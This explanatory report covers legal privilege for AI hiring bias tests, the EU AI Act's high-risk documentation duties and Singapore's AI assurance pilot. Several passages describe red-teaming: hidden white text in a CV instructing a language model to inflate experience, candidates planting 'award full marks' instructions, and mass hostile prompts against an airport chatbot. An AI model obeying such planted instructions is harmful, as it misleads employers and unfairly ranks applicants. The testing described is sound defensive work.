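Bias tests that a company can disclose are becoming more valuable in some states. Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut can't defend against a discrimination claim by saying they used automated software. The state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, but that evidence doesn't guarantee protection, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). An employer can't get credit for a test it refuses to disclose. It also can't count on showing a privileged test to the commission while keeping it from private plaintiffs. In 2012, a federal appeals court ruled that a company that voluntarily gives privileged documents to the government loses the privilege against private plaintiffs too. That ruling binds federal courts in California and the other western states, but not in Connecticut.

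Lawyers commonly suggest doing both kinds of testing and keeping them apart. Houston Harbaugh recommends this, and Ballard Spahr's *AI in Workforce Decisions* (2026) similarly pairs privileged assessments with internal governance. The compliance team might run the same test every quarter, file the results and fix any problems it finds. The lawyers would commission their own tests when they had a legal question, such as whether a rejected applicant's complaint had merit. They would choose the data for those tests and store the results separately.

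The company has to set this up in advance. Houston Harbaugh expects a privilege claim to fail if the company runs a routine test and calls it privileged only after someone complains. Morrison Foerster's *Algorithms as Exhibit A* warns that sending AI materials to a lawyer later does not automatically protect them. As more laws require or encourage bias audits, plaintiffs will find it easier to argue that a test was ordinary compliance work.

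The arrangement is hardest to maintain when the lawyers find a fault that the routine tests missed. Sharing the results with the engineers weakens the privilege, but if the lawyers keep quiet, the software goes on rejecting people. A sensible solution is for the lawyers to recommend a new routine test, such as one that reports applicants over 55 separately. The compliance team would then find the fault itself and record it as usual. The company could no longer keep the fault secret, but it could keep its lawyers' analysis confidential.

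A company that runs both private and public tests can also more easily select flattering results. If half of all reasonable test sets would give its software a passing ratio (above 0.8), lawyers who privately tried four independent sets would have a 94% chance of finding at least one that passed (1 − 0.5⁴). The company could then use a similar set for its public test, and readers would not know about the other three. An auditor can guard against this by choosing the test data without the company's help.

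### Whether secrecy makes companies test more

Borhani (2025) argues in *Workday Case Shows Auditing AI Hiring Tools Is Crucial* that privilege can let a vendor and an employer discuss problems more openly. He is a consultant at Charles River Associates, and much of the other commentary on the ruling comes from law firms that defend employers. But the argument has some force, because a company that expects every bad result to reach a plaintiff may decide not to test at all.

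The objection is that the people who most need the results don't get them. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software. Suppose a vendor of that size found in a privileged test that a feature penalised applicants for career breaks. Every customer using the feature could be breaking the law without knowing it, and the vendor would risk losing privilege if it told them why. Favro recommends that companies consider giving access only to lawyers and the technical experts they direct, which would exclude most of the people who could prevent the same failure elsewhere. Even the open discussion that Borhani wants would be legally risky, because a vendor and an employer may later blame each other in court.

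The objection seems stronger for routine testing. Privilege is useful when a company needs to know whether it has broken the law, but it is a bad basis for a testing programme meant to find faults and get them fixed.

### What an employer should put in the contract

Favro suggests that companies holding other people's data consider contracts that limit their own right to obtain or use it, so that a court is less likely to order them to produce it. This suits vendors, but CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) points out that the employer may then have to produce the data itself in response to a subpoena. It recommends that employers negotiate rights to their applicant and scoring data and to the results of bias tests, and define the vendor's duties in lawsuits and regulatory inquiries.

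The most useful contract term may be a right to export a record for each applicant that shows which features were switched on, their version and settings, the score, and what happened next. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features and that each customer switches on and configures them. Without such a record, an employer that is sued may be unable to show whether the software ever scored the plaintiff.

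A right to the vendor's test results is harder to get. If the tests are privileged, the vendor will probably refuse, since sharing the results with customers could destroy the privilege. The employer should instead ask for a separate test that both companies can disclose. Borhani suggests agreeing at the start on the audit's scope, methods and frequency, and repeating it after significant changes to the software or its training data. He also recommends matched-pair tests, in which invented applications differ only in a sign of age, sex or race. The employer would need the vendor's cooperation to run these applications through the real system.

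The contract should also specify how long each side keeps its records. The plaintiffs accused Workday of failing to retain audit data from 2023 and 2024, and CDF Labor Law warns that a court or agency may infer discrimination when an employer did not keep the data needed to check for it. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) also recommends audit rights, promises about bias testing, and indemnities, which would require the vendor to cover some of the employer's losses. A promise to test is of little use unless the contract describes the test. An indemnity may pay for a lawsuit, but the employer would still need evidence to win it.

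A small employer is unlikely to persuade a vendor with thousands of customers to rewrite its standard terms. But the employer can regularly download its own applicant records while it still has access, and compare how often people in each group advance, without needing the vendor's permission or code.

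## The technical file the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems

Workday was able to withhold its bias tests from the people suing it. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) will require a company that launches hiring software in the EU from 2 December 2027 to put its test reports in a technical file and show them to regulators on request. The Act regulates high-risk AI systems much as older EU laws regulate lifts and toys. The manufacturer checks that the product meets the legal requirements, keeps the evidence, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, and can then sell the product in every member state. Most high-risk AI systems don't need approval from a public authority before they are sold.

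An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that must have an outside check under existing EU safety law, as many medical devices must. Or its use may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, and access to services such as credit. The list includes software that filters job applications but not a retailer's refund chatbot, although customers must know that they are talking to a machine. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task, but the exemption doesn't cover tools that profile people.

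Most of the duties fall on the "provider", which develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. This is usually the vendor. A company that builds a high-risk system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

### From the list of risks to the test report

Suppose a Dutch company with 60 employees sells CVGrade, a fictional product that scores job applicants from 0 to 100 and recommends interviewing those who score 60 or more. A language model from a larger developer extracts jobs and qualifications from each CV, and the company's own model calculates the score.

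The company's first document is a risk register. *Article 9* of the Act requires providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. CVGrade might score older applicants too low or misread an unusual layout, and an employer might misuse it by rejecting everyone who scores below 60 without reading their CVs. The company should design each risk out where it can, add controls where it can't, and give employers the information they need. It must then judge the residual risk acceptable. The Act sets no numerical limit, so a regulator would have to examine the company's reasons.

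The second document is a test plan. Under Article 9, providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand, so they can't choose a pass mark after seeing the results. For CVGrade, experienced recruiters decide which past applicants were suitable, and the company counts a miss when the software scores a suitable person below 60. The company sets a 10% limit on the miss rate, and the top of the rate's 95% interval must fall below that limit both overall and for each age group.

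The third is a data sheet, which records where the data came from, how the company selected and labelled it, and which applicants it underrepresents. Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, according to *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025). Providers must also look for biases in the data and try to correct them. A useful record for CVGrade would compare the ages, sexes and occupations in its data with those of the people who apply to its customers.

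Testing for racial bias requires data that European privacy law normally restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lets providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias, but only when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The company must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it after correcting the bias. An outside auditor may therefore be unable to rerun the test, which makes the written report more important. Age and sex are not in the restricted category, so CVGrade's maker can test for age and sex bias under the ordinary privacy rules.

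In the first test, CVGrade missed 42 of 600 suitable applicants, or 7%. The top of the confidence interval was just above 9%, so it passed overall. But it missed 9 of the 60 applicants over 55, or 15%, and because that group is so small, the true rate could be above 25%. The company can't report only the 7%, because the technical file must give the accuracy for specific groups as well as overall.

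The company finds that its model gives people lower scores for qualifications they earned long ago, and corrects the model. A retest with another 60 older applicants would be too small, because the software could pass only by missing at most one person, and a product with a true miss rate of 5% would fail about four times in five. The company therefore retests with 300 new applicants over 55. CVGrade misses 17 of them, or 5.7%, and the top of the interval is about 9%. The company also repeats the overall test, because the correction could have made the scores worse for younger applicants.

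Evaluation results go into the technical documentation, which the company must complete before it sells the product. *Annex IV* of the EU AI Act requires this file to include the system's purpose, version, design, data and oversight measures, an explanation of why the performance metrics are appropriate, and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". Reports of failed tests belong in the file along with reports of successful ones, so the company can't show a regulator only its best result.

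Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The miss rate is evidence of accuracy, and the company must declare its accuracy levels in the instructions it gives employers. To test robustness, it could put 200 CVs into several layouts and record how often the recommendation changes. To test security, a red team could hide white text in a CV telling the language model to exaggerate the applicant's experience. The reports should state how many attacks succeeded and what the company did about them.

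The European Commission's *Article 11* lets smaller companies use a simplified form, which the Commission has to produce, for their technical documentation. CVGrade's maker would qualify. The form may save it some writing, but it would still have to run the tests.

### Oversight, logs and monitoring

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and they should know that people tend to trust automated results too much. For a system that scores job applications, a trial would be better evidence of effective oversight than the presence of an override button. In the trial, 12 recruiters might each review applications containing five deliberately wrong scores. If they correct only 21 of the 60 errors, the button isn't an adequate control. The company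 might then hide the score until the recruiter has read the CV, and repeat the trial. The oversight report should include both results.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. CVGrade's log should contain at least the time, software version, score and recommendation for each application. *Record keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, also recommends logging users' changes, which would show when recruiters overrode a score.

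*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of system events alone do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible or from oversight that nobody carried out. Regulators may read Article 12 more narrowly, but ordinary logs can miss these failures. If a recruiter accepts an AI system's low score for a candidate, for example, the log won't show whether she opened the CV.

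Providers must keep the technical file for 10 years but may have to keep logs for only six months, according to Flux Point Studios, a technology vendor. An applicant who complains after eight months might find that the company still has the file describing how CVGrade was supposed to work but has deleted the record of her application. A sensible company would keep logs for as long as people have to bring a claim, as far as privacy law allows.

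After the sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse information about how the system performs, following a monitoring plan that forms part of the technical file. CVGrade's maker can't rely on feedback about the people its customers interview, because nobody learns how good the rejected applicants were. Under the plan, recruiters at several customers could read a random sample of low-scoring CVs each quarter, without seeing the scores, and count the suitable applicants the software missed. The Commission is due to publish guidance and a voluntary template for such plans by 2 September 2027.

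Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for meeting the Act's requirements with every version. The procedures cover testing, data, suppliers, incident reports and responsibility for decisions. A manual describes them, and release records show whether staff follow them. For example, a record might show that the quality manager held back version 2.4 for nine days because it had failed a test.

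### Who carries out the assessment

A high-risk system must undergo a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it is sold. The European Commission's *Article 43* allows or requires different procedures for different systems. A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out these assessments.

| System | Who assesses it |
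|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as CV screening or credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Products under existing safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever must assess the product under that law |

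The provider of CVGrade therefore assesses itself. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, checks the technical file against the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match what the file describes. The provider would be wise to give this job to someone who didn't build the product and to keep a signed report of the findings, including any disagreement.

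The last document is the EU declaration of conformity. In it, the company identifies CVGrade, states on its sole responsibility that the product complies with the Act, lists any standards it used, and signs. It then attaches the CE mark and registers the product in an EU database. The mark customers see on CVGrade is based on the seller's own assessment.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after it is sold, changes that the provider planned and described in the original file don't count as substantial modifications. CVGrade's maker could describe in that file how it will retrain its scoring model and which tests each new version must pass. An unplanned switch to another language model could require a new assessment if it affected the product's compliance.

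### What suppliers and employers must do

CVGrade's maker can't complete its file without help from the developer of the language model. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the developer will provide. The 2026 amendments specifically include AI models in this rule, and a supplier that breaks it can now face a fine. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. (Developers of general-purpose models have other duties under the Act too, and those with the most capable models have additional ones.)

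Article 25 also applies when a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one. For example, an employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider and must assemble the whole file. The chatbot's original provider must then give the employer access for testing, an explanation of known limitations and failure modes, and enough technical documentation to assess compliance. The original provider does not have to do this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

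According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission's draft guidance would apply the high-risk duties to providers of multi-purpose AI unless they consistently exclude high-risk uses in their documentation, marketing and contracts. An employer that uses the AI for an excluded purpose could have to give regulators a complete technical file, with no right to the developer's test results. A compliance team should check the supplier's terms before anyone builds a prototype.

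An employer that simply buys CVGrade has fewer duties. Article 26 requires it to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure any input data it controls is relevant. It must monitor the system, report serious problems and keep the logs it holds. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system to help decide on their applications. Before it uses such a system on its own staff, for example to choose people for promotion, it must inform them and their representatives. Its evidence of compliance would be training records, notices, logs and a record of any problem it reported.

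The employer should also check whether the provider's tests cover the settings the employer uses. If CVGrade's provider tested a cut-off of 60 and the employer interviews only people who score 80 or more, the 7% miss rate doesn't apply. The employer would probably miss more than 7% of suitable applicants, and it would need to run its own test to find the actual rate.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use it. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must describe who might be harmed, who will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. A public hospital that uses CVGrade would need one, but a private retailer using it for the same purpose would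 not. Since the 2026 amendments, deployers can reuse relevant parts of an assessment done under privacy law.

### What a harmonised standard adds

The Act's requirements are general. Article 15, for example, requires "appropriate" accuracy without specifying how to measure it. Harmonised standards, which are European standards requested by the Commission and cited in the EU's Official Journal, are supposed to supply the technical detail. If a company follows one, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it doesn't (a "presumption of conformity"). A company can choose another method, but must then describe its solutions in detail in the technical file. For a biometric system, following the standards also lets the provider avoid assessment by a notified body.

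The standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC announced the first standard, EN 18286, in July 2026 (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It covers quality management systems and is separate from ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

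*Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), from BSI, the UK's standards body, states that EN 18286 provides a presumption of conformity, but that depends on the standard being cited in the Official Journal. European Parliament Research describes EN 18286 as a harmonised standard published in October 2026. That may be the date of the citation, but a company should check the Journal before relying on it. Even with the citation, the presumption would cover only the quality management requirements, so CVGrade's maker could follow EN 18286 perfectly and still sell software that treats older applicants unfairly. The other standards, which should cover areas such as accuracy and data, were still in development in October.

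### The dates that now apply

The official reasons for postponing the high-risk rules included the delay in the standards and member states' slowness in setting up the authorities and assessment arrangements. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, and duties concerning staff's knowledge of AI |
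| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies, general-purpose models and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including disclosure of chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including hiring and credit scoring |
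| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under existing safety law |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. If the company sells even one copy of CVGrade in November 2027, before the deadline, it can go on selling the same design to private employers without a technical file. The company therefore has a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements. If it discovers in 2028 that CVGrade is unfair to older applicants, a thorough redesign could make the full requirements apply. Leaving the fault alone would not, though the company could still be liable under discrimination law. Employers buying hiring software in 2028 should therefore ask when the vendor first sold that design and whether it has a declaration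 of conformity.

In June, Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that European banks welcomed the extra time. But in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the demands on high-risk systems are excessive and that the amendments mostly postponed them without easing them. The amendments reduced some paperwork, especially for smaller companies, but CVGrade's maker would still need nearly everything described above.

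### The case for and against self-assessment

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a Commission estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems. If CVGrade has 80 customers, that is roughly €300 to €500 each. An employer that builds its own similar tool would bear the whole cost. The estimate was made before the rules apply, so it can't show what companies will actually spend. A company that has never tested its product by age or sex could easily spend more.

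An outside assessment would add a fee and probably a wait, as indirect evidence suggests a shortage of assessors. The amendments temporarily let notified bodies for other products assess the AI in those products, provided that authorities have already checked certain aspects of their competence, and give them until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the Act. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other self-assessed uses, but it must first consider whether notified bodies have the capacity. If every vendor of hiring software needed a certificate in December 2027, some good products would probably be delayed.

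The other argument for self-assessment is that a provider knows its system better than an outside assessor does. CVGrade's engineers know which occupations are rare in the data and which parts of the code have caused trouble. An assessor who spent two weeks with the file might check every heading in Annex IV and still miss the problem with old qualifications.

The objection is that the company makes every decision that affects the result. It picks the 600 applicants and the recruiters who judge them, sets the 10% limit, and decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. If it defined the oldest group as "over 40", good results for people in their forties might hide bad results for people over 55. None of this would necessarily be dishonest, and an applicant would be unlikely to find out, because the technical file isn't public.

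New York City's law requires an independent auditor but doesn't require anyone to fix a bad result. The EU requires much more testing and requires companies to deal with what they find, but it lets sellers of hiring software check their own compliance.

Regulators can make up for some of this by examining files after the sale. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The lower figure applies to small companies, so CVGrade's maker, with sales of €8 million, would risk at most €240,000. If regulators examined a random one in 20 files each year, a product on sale for five years would have about a 23% chance of being examined. That might deter a careless company if regulators reran some of the tests, but probably not if they only checked that the documents existed.

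Self-assessment seems reasonable for the first years, given how few standards and assessors there are. Those assessors would be most useful checking products like CVGrade, which can reject thousands of people who have no way of knowing that the software made a mistake. Until the Commission requires outside assessment of such products, a large employer can ask for an independent test as a condition of buying.

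## What happened when 17 companies had their AI applications tested

A buyer who insists on an independent test of an AI product has to find a tester and decide what the test should cover. In 2025 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, organised a trial of such testing called the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how the companies chose and ran their tests. It doesn't give the applications' scores, because the organisers never asked to see them.

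About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including France, Taiwan and the United States. They covered about ten industries, including banking, healthcare and technology. Twelve of the applications were for staff and five were for customers or the public. Sixteen were in use, though seven of those were in beta or open only to a limited group. The report calls all 17 companies "deployers", but five were vendors whose products were intended for business clients.

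The organisers required each application to use a large language model, or a similar model that also handles images or sound, and to be live or intended to go live. An outside firm had to test how the whole application behaved, rather than test only the model inside it or check whether the company had followed its procedures.

### Why they tested whole applications

AI developers and researchers mostly test models, but a company's customers use an application, which combines a model with documents, databases, filters and standing instructions. Any of these can fail. In the refund chatbot example, nine of the 12 wrong answers came from an outdated policy page, so testing the underlying model alone would not have found them.

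Thirteen of the 17 applications used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and passes the relevant text to the model. A good model that receives the wrong page will probably give the wrong answer. *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*, the testing firm Resaro's account of its part in the pilot, reports that the same model could pass tests for hallucinations (false statements a model makes up) in one system and fail them in another. Resaro sells application testing and gives no figures, but the claim is plausible.

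### Choosing which failures to look for

Martin Saerbeck of Aiquris, one of the testing firms, said that running tests and computing numbers was easy compared with knowing which tests to run and how to interpret them. Some pairs of companies and testers began with a long list of AI risks and cut it down. Others began with what would do the most damage in their own use, which is usually faster but harder to defend to a regulator. Fourtitude, which makes customer service chatbots for Malaysian public bodies and utilities, worried about answers that would offend religious or racial sensitivities.

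Inaccuracy was the most common concern, followed by unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the application's use. Companies tested only some of the risks they considered important, because the pilot was short.

Letting a company choose its own scope can leave gaps. Mind Interview, a Taiwanese vendor, makes software that scores job candidates' answers to interview questions. Its tester, Fairly AI, assigned identical answers to invented candidates of different sexes and races, and compared the scores using the impact ratios from New York City's law. This can show whether the software reacts to a candidate's stated sex or race, but because every candidate had the same answers, it can't show whether the software marks down phrasing that is more common in one group. AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* (2025) also puts security out of scope, on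 the grounds that the software is for internal use. But candidates write the text it scores, and one could include an instruction to award full marks.

### Building test cases without suitable data

In 13 of the 17 cases, finding or creating test data was a problem. Companies had few past examples, couldn't share confidential ones, or had no record of the right answers. Testers used public benchmarks (ready-made sets of test questions) in only five cases, because no public benchmark covers a company's internal documents.

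They wrote or generated most of their test cases instead. For an insurer's road safety chatbot, a language model generated questions from the document the chatbot relied on. This is quick, but the questions will tend to be ones the document answers. Real users also ask about things it leaves out, which is when a chatbot is most likely to invent something. For ten applications, testers simulated unusual but innocent requests, and for seven they used red teaming.

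Most testers ran a few hundred cases, which is enough to find common failures but not rare ones. A guest article in the main report gives about 10,000 as the number of prompts needed to catch a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence, but the correct number is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only 63%. IMDA later repeated the mistake in its official testing guide, so a compliance team that copies the figure into a test plan will greatly overestimate its chance of catching rare failures.

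### An anti-money-laundering assistant

Banks use software that raises alerts about customers who may be laundering money, and investigators decide which alerts to pursue. Tookitaki, a vendor, built FinMate to summarise each alert and answer investigators' questions. AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) prioritises two risks. A summary could get a fact wrong and lead to a bad decision, or an employee could use the assistant for something forbidden, such as looking up another customer's personal data.

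Resaro had no real client data, so it created alerts whose facts it knew. It tested 400 summaries: 200 in English, 100 in Mandarin, and 100 from alerts it had deliberately damaged with typos, missing values or impossible figures such as negative ages. It also asked the chatbot 300 questions, some of which were attempts to misuse it.

Resaro measured the summaries' precision (the share of stated facts that are right) and recall (the share of the alert's facts that the summary correctly conveys). If an alert contains 20 facts and the summary includes 18 of them but gets one wrong, precision is 17 ÷ 18, or 94%, and recall is 17 ÷ 20, or 85%. Neither figure shows which facts are missing. An investigator needs to know that a customer is on a sanctions list but can manage without his middle name, so results for the most important facts are worth reporting separately.

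A language model extracted the facts from each summary, and simple rules then compared them with the originals. If the model misses a fact that a summary contains, FinMate's measured recall will be too low. Testers can estimate how often this happens by extracting the facts from about 50 summaries by hand.

Neither company published any scores. Resaro writes that the testing helped to confirm that "governance controls were airtight", but 300 questions can't establish that. Even if all 300 had been attempts at misuse and FinMate had refused every one, up to 1% of such attempts could still succeed, by the rule of three.

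### A medical summariser

Changi General Hospital in Singapore built an application that reads a patient's colonoscopy and tissue reports, summarises them, and recommends when to examine the patient again. It is supposed to follow US guidelines, and a mistake could delay a needed examination. The hospital had been scoring the summaries with an off-the-shelf metric but wasn't sure the scores matched its experts' judgement.

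The tester, SoftServe, divided the problem into two steps, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025). The application first has to extract eight facts, such as the number and size of the polyps, and then apply the guidelines to them. SoftServe took about 100 anonymised past reports for which experts had supplied the right answers, and compared the application's facts and recommendations with the experts'. It also wrote the guidelines as code to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts. The answers were specific enough that ordinary code could do all the scoring.

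The hospital and SoftServe kept the scores confidential but published one important finding, that the application sometimes made the right recommendation after getting the facts wrong. Suppose the guidelines call for an early re-examination if a patient has several polyps or one large one. If a patient has both and the application misses the large polyp, it will still give the right advice. If the next patient has only a large polyp, the same mistake would produce the wrong advice. A test that checked only the final recommendations would count the first patient as a success.

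The testing had faults too. SoftServe's code left out some unusual cases, and the reason for some recommendations was unclear when compared with the guidelines. The case study also suggests that extracting one fact at a time was much more accurate than extracting all eight at once, but the comparison wasn't fair because SoftServe used the first method on the experts' answers and the second on the application's.

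The hospital hoped to use the application widely without a person checking every summary. Testing a hundred reports isn't enough to justify that, because even with a perfect score, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%. The case study mentions validating 1,000 examples, which would lower that limit to about 0.3% with no errors.

### When a language model does the marking

Code can check the number of polyps, but it can't easily judge whether an email to a wealthy client is coherent. People can, but they are slow and expensive. Testers therefore often gave the marking to a second language model, known as an LLM judge. They used LLM judges and human reviewers about equally often, in 13 or 14 of the 17 cases each. (The main report's text and table give the two totals the opposite way round.)

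The bank Standard Chartered had the accounting firm PwC test a tool that drafts emails for relationship managers to send to clients, using the client's data and the bank's view of the markets. The main risks were false statements and breaches of the bank's own rules, such as a ban on promising returns. The bank provided 20 invented customers and two draft emails for each, then worked with PwC to create more.

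AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025) explains that PwC's judge compared each draft with the source data to find invented or contradictory statements. PwC also had the tool write several drafts from the same data and measured how similar they were, though similar drafts can all contain the same mistake. To check drafts against the bank's rules, PwC turned the tool's standing instructions into a checklist and had the judge count how many requirements each draft met. This shows whether the tool follows its instructions, but any rule the bank forgot to include in them would also be missing from the checklist.

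Human experts marked some of the drafts to check the judge. The case study doesn't report how often the experts and the judge agreed. As a hypothetical example of what to look for, suppose they both mark 200 emails.

| | Judge flags the email | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts find an error | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Experts find no error | 9 | 171 | 180 |

The judge and the experts agree on 185 of the 200 emails, or 92.5%, but a judge that passed every email would agree with the experts 90% of the time. The agreement rate is less useful than knowing that this judge catches 70% of the bad emails (14 of 20) and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones (9 of 180).

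The bank can use those two rates to correct the judge's later results. If the true error rate is *p*, the judge will flag 0.70*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) of all emails. Suppose it flags 11.5% of 2,000 new emails. Then *p* is (0.115 − 0.05) ÷ (0.70 − 0.05), or 10%. If the bank then improves the tool and the judge flags 7.6% of the next 2,000, *p* is 4%. Errors have fallen by 60%, but the judge's flags have fallen by only about a third, so without the correction the bank might conclude that the improvement was barely worthwhile.

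The correction's accuracy depends on the experts' sample, which had only 20 bad emails. The judge's true catch rate could therefore be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, which puts the first version's error rate between roughly 8% and 16%. The experts would need to mark more bad emails to narrow this range. They should also mark a new sample after any major change, because the new version may make a kind of mistake that the judge misses.

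### Attacking an airport's chatbot

Changi Airport's AskMax chatbot answers travellers' questions about topics like check-in, shops and transport. Two firms tested it. One of them, PRISM Eval, sent it about 27,000 hostile prompts in six categories, including hate, violence and illegal activities. A judge scored each answer from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information) and counted a score of 3 or more as a successful attack.

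Guardrails AI simulated about 100 ordinary and unusual conversations on each topic. It looked for hallucinations, toxic language and over-refusal, which means declining a question that the chatbot has the information to answer. It tested for over-refusal because a chatbot that refused everything would do perfectly on the hostile prompts. Guardrails AI used a separate automated judge for each problem, and adjusted the judges over three or four rounds until their decisions matched what the airport wanted.

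PRISM Eval reported the average number of steps needed to get a bad answer from the chatbot, rather than a failure rate. If that average rose from 12 to 60 after a fix, the chatbot would be harder to break. But AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) notes that the industry has no accepted threshold for "sufficiently robust", so the airport had to judge the results by its own expectations.

The plan was to measure a baseline, make improvements and test again, which is the sequence a mitigation record documents. The published study doesn't describe what the airport changed or the results of any retest.

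### What the companies disclosed

| Application | Reported effort | Published findings | Reported changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-money-laundering assistant | About 150 hours | None specific | Better testing practices and resilience, without details |
| Medical summariser | About 30 hours | Right advice sometimes followed wrong facts | Prompt altered so that testers could check each fact |
| Bank's email drafter | About 620 hours | Unspecified strengths and ambiguities | None |
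| Airport chatbot (hostile prompts only) | About 100 hours, plus a week of the developer's time | None specific | None |

The pilot is therefore good evidence about how to test an application and roughly how much work that takes, but poor evidence about how often applications fail or whether outside testing improves them. Participation was voluntary, and companies with a badly flawed product had little reason to volunteer. The pilot also had no control group of similar applications without an outside tester, so the companies might have made even the published improvements anyway.

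The secrecy was probably necessary, because a company is unlikely to volunteer if the organisers will publish its AI application's mistakes. But outsiders therefore can't rely on the case studies as assurance. The Standard Chartered case study carries a disclaimer that nobody should use or rely on the information for any purpose outside the pilot. A prospective customer would need to see the tester's private report. A reasonable compromise for future pilots would be to publish how many serious failures each tester found and how many remained after a retest, without describing them.

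Outsiders also can't tell how much a result depends on the choice of tester. Participants wanted standards that would lead two testers to the same result for the same system. The organisers could have checked how close testers' results already were by giving two firms the same application and instructions. The airport had two testers, but they used different methods and mostly looked for different problems.

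### The Starter Kit

IMDA turned the lessons into voluntary guidelines for testing applications before launch. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*, the draft published with the pilot's findings covered hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial attack. After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) added bias in decision-making.

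A company using the kit decides which of the five risks apply, sets a threshold for each, runs the tests and compares the results with the thresholds. It tests the application's final output first and then its components, particularly if the output is disappointing. It can test a component alone or remove it and see what changes. For example, if a chatbot leaks customer data just as often with its output filter switched off, the filter isn't reducing the leaks.

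IMDA doesn't set a pass mark, because a medical application needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. It suggests using at least 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. A chatbot that answers all 50 questions correctly could still be wrong up to 6% of the time, so a company that accepts an error rate of at most 1% would need about 300 prompts without a failure. The kit's advice to run tests repeatedly and calculate confidence intervals should help companies notice when a test set is too small.

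IMDA also describes how the company CREX applied the guidance to a platform that reports carbon emissions. The main danger was that the AI would invent figures, so CREX tied its output to a verified database, tested it against known answers and added human checks. This account gives more detail on what the company changed than most of the pilot's case studies do, but like them, it comes from an organisation promoting the kit.

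### More tests, accredited testers and agents

In July 2025 the organisers turned the pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) says that each test lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report, but does not give the application regulatory approval. Testing firms can use the programme to find customers, which may encourage good work but also gives them a reason not to embarrass the companies they test.

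By May 2026 the total had reached 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). This matches the pilot's 17 plus 13 new ones. AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) shows that Changi General Hospital, Fourtitude and the technology company NCS came back with another project and a different tester. Their return suggests they found the first test useful, which readers can't tell from the published results.

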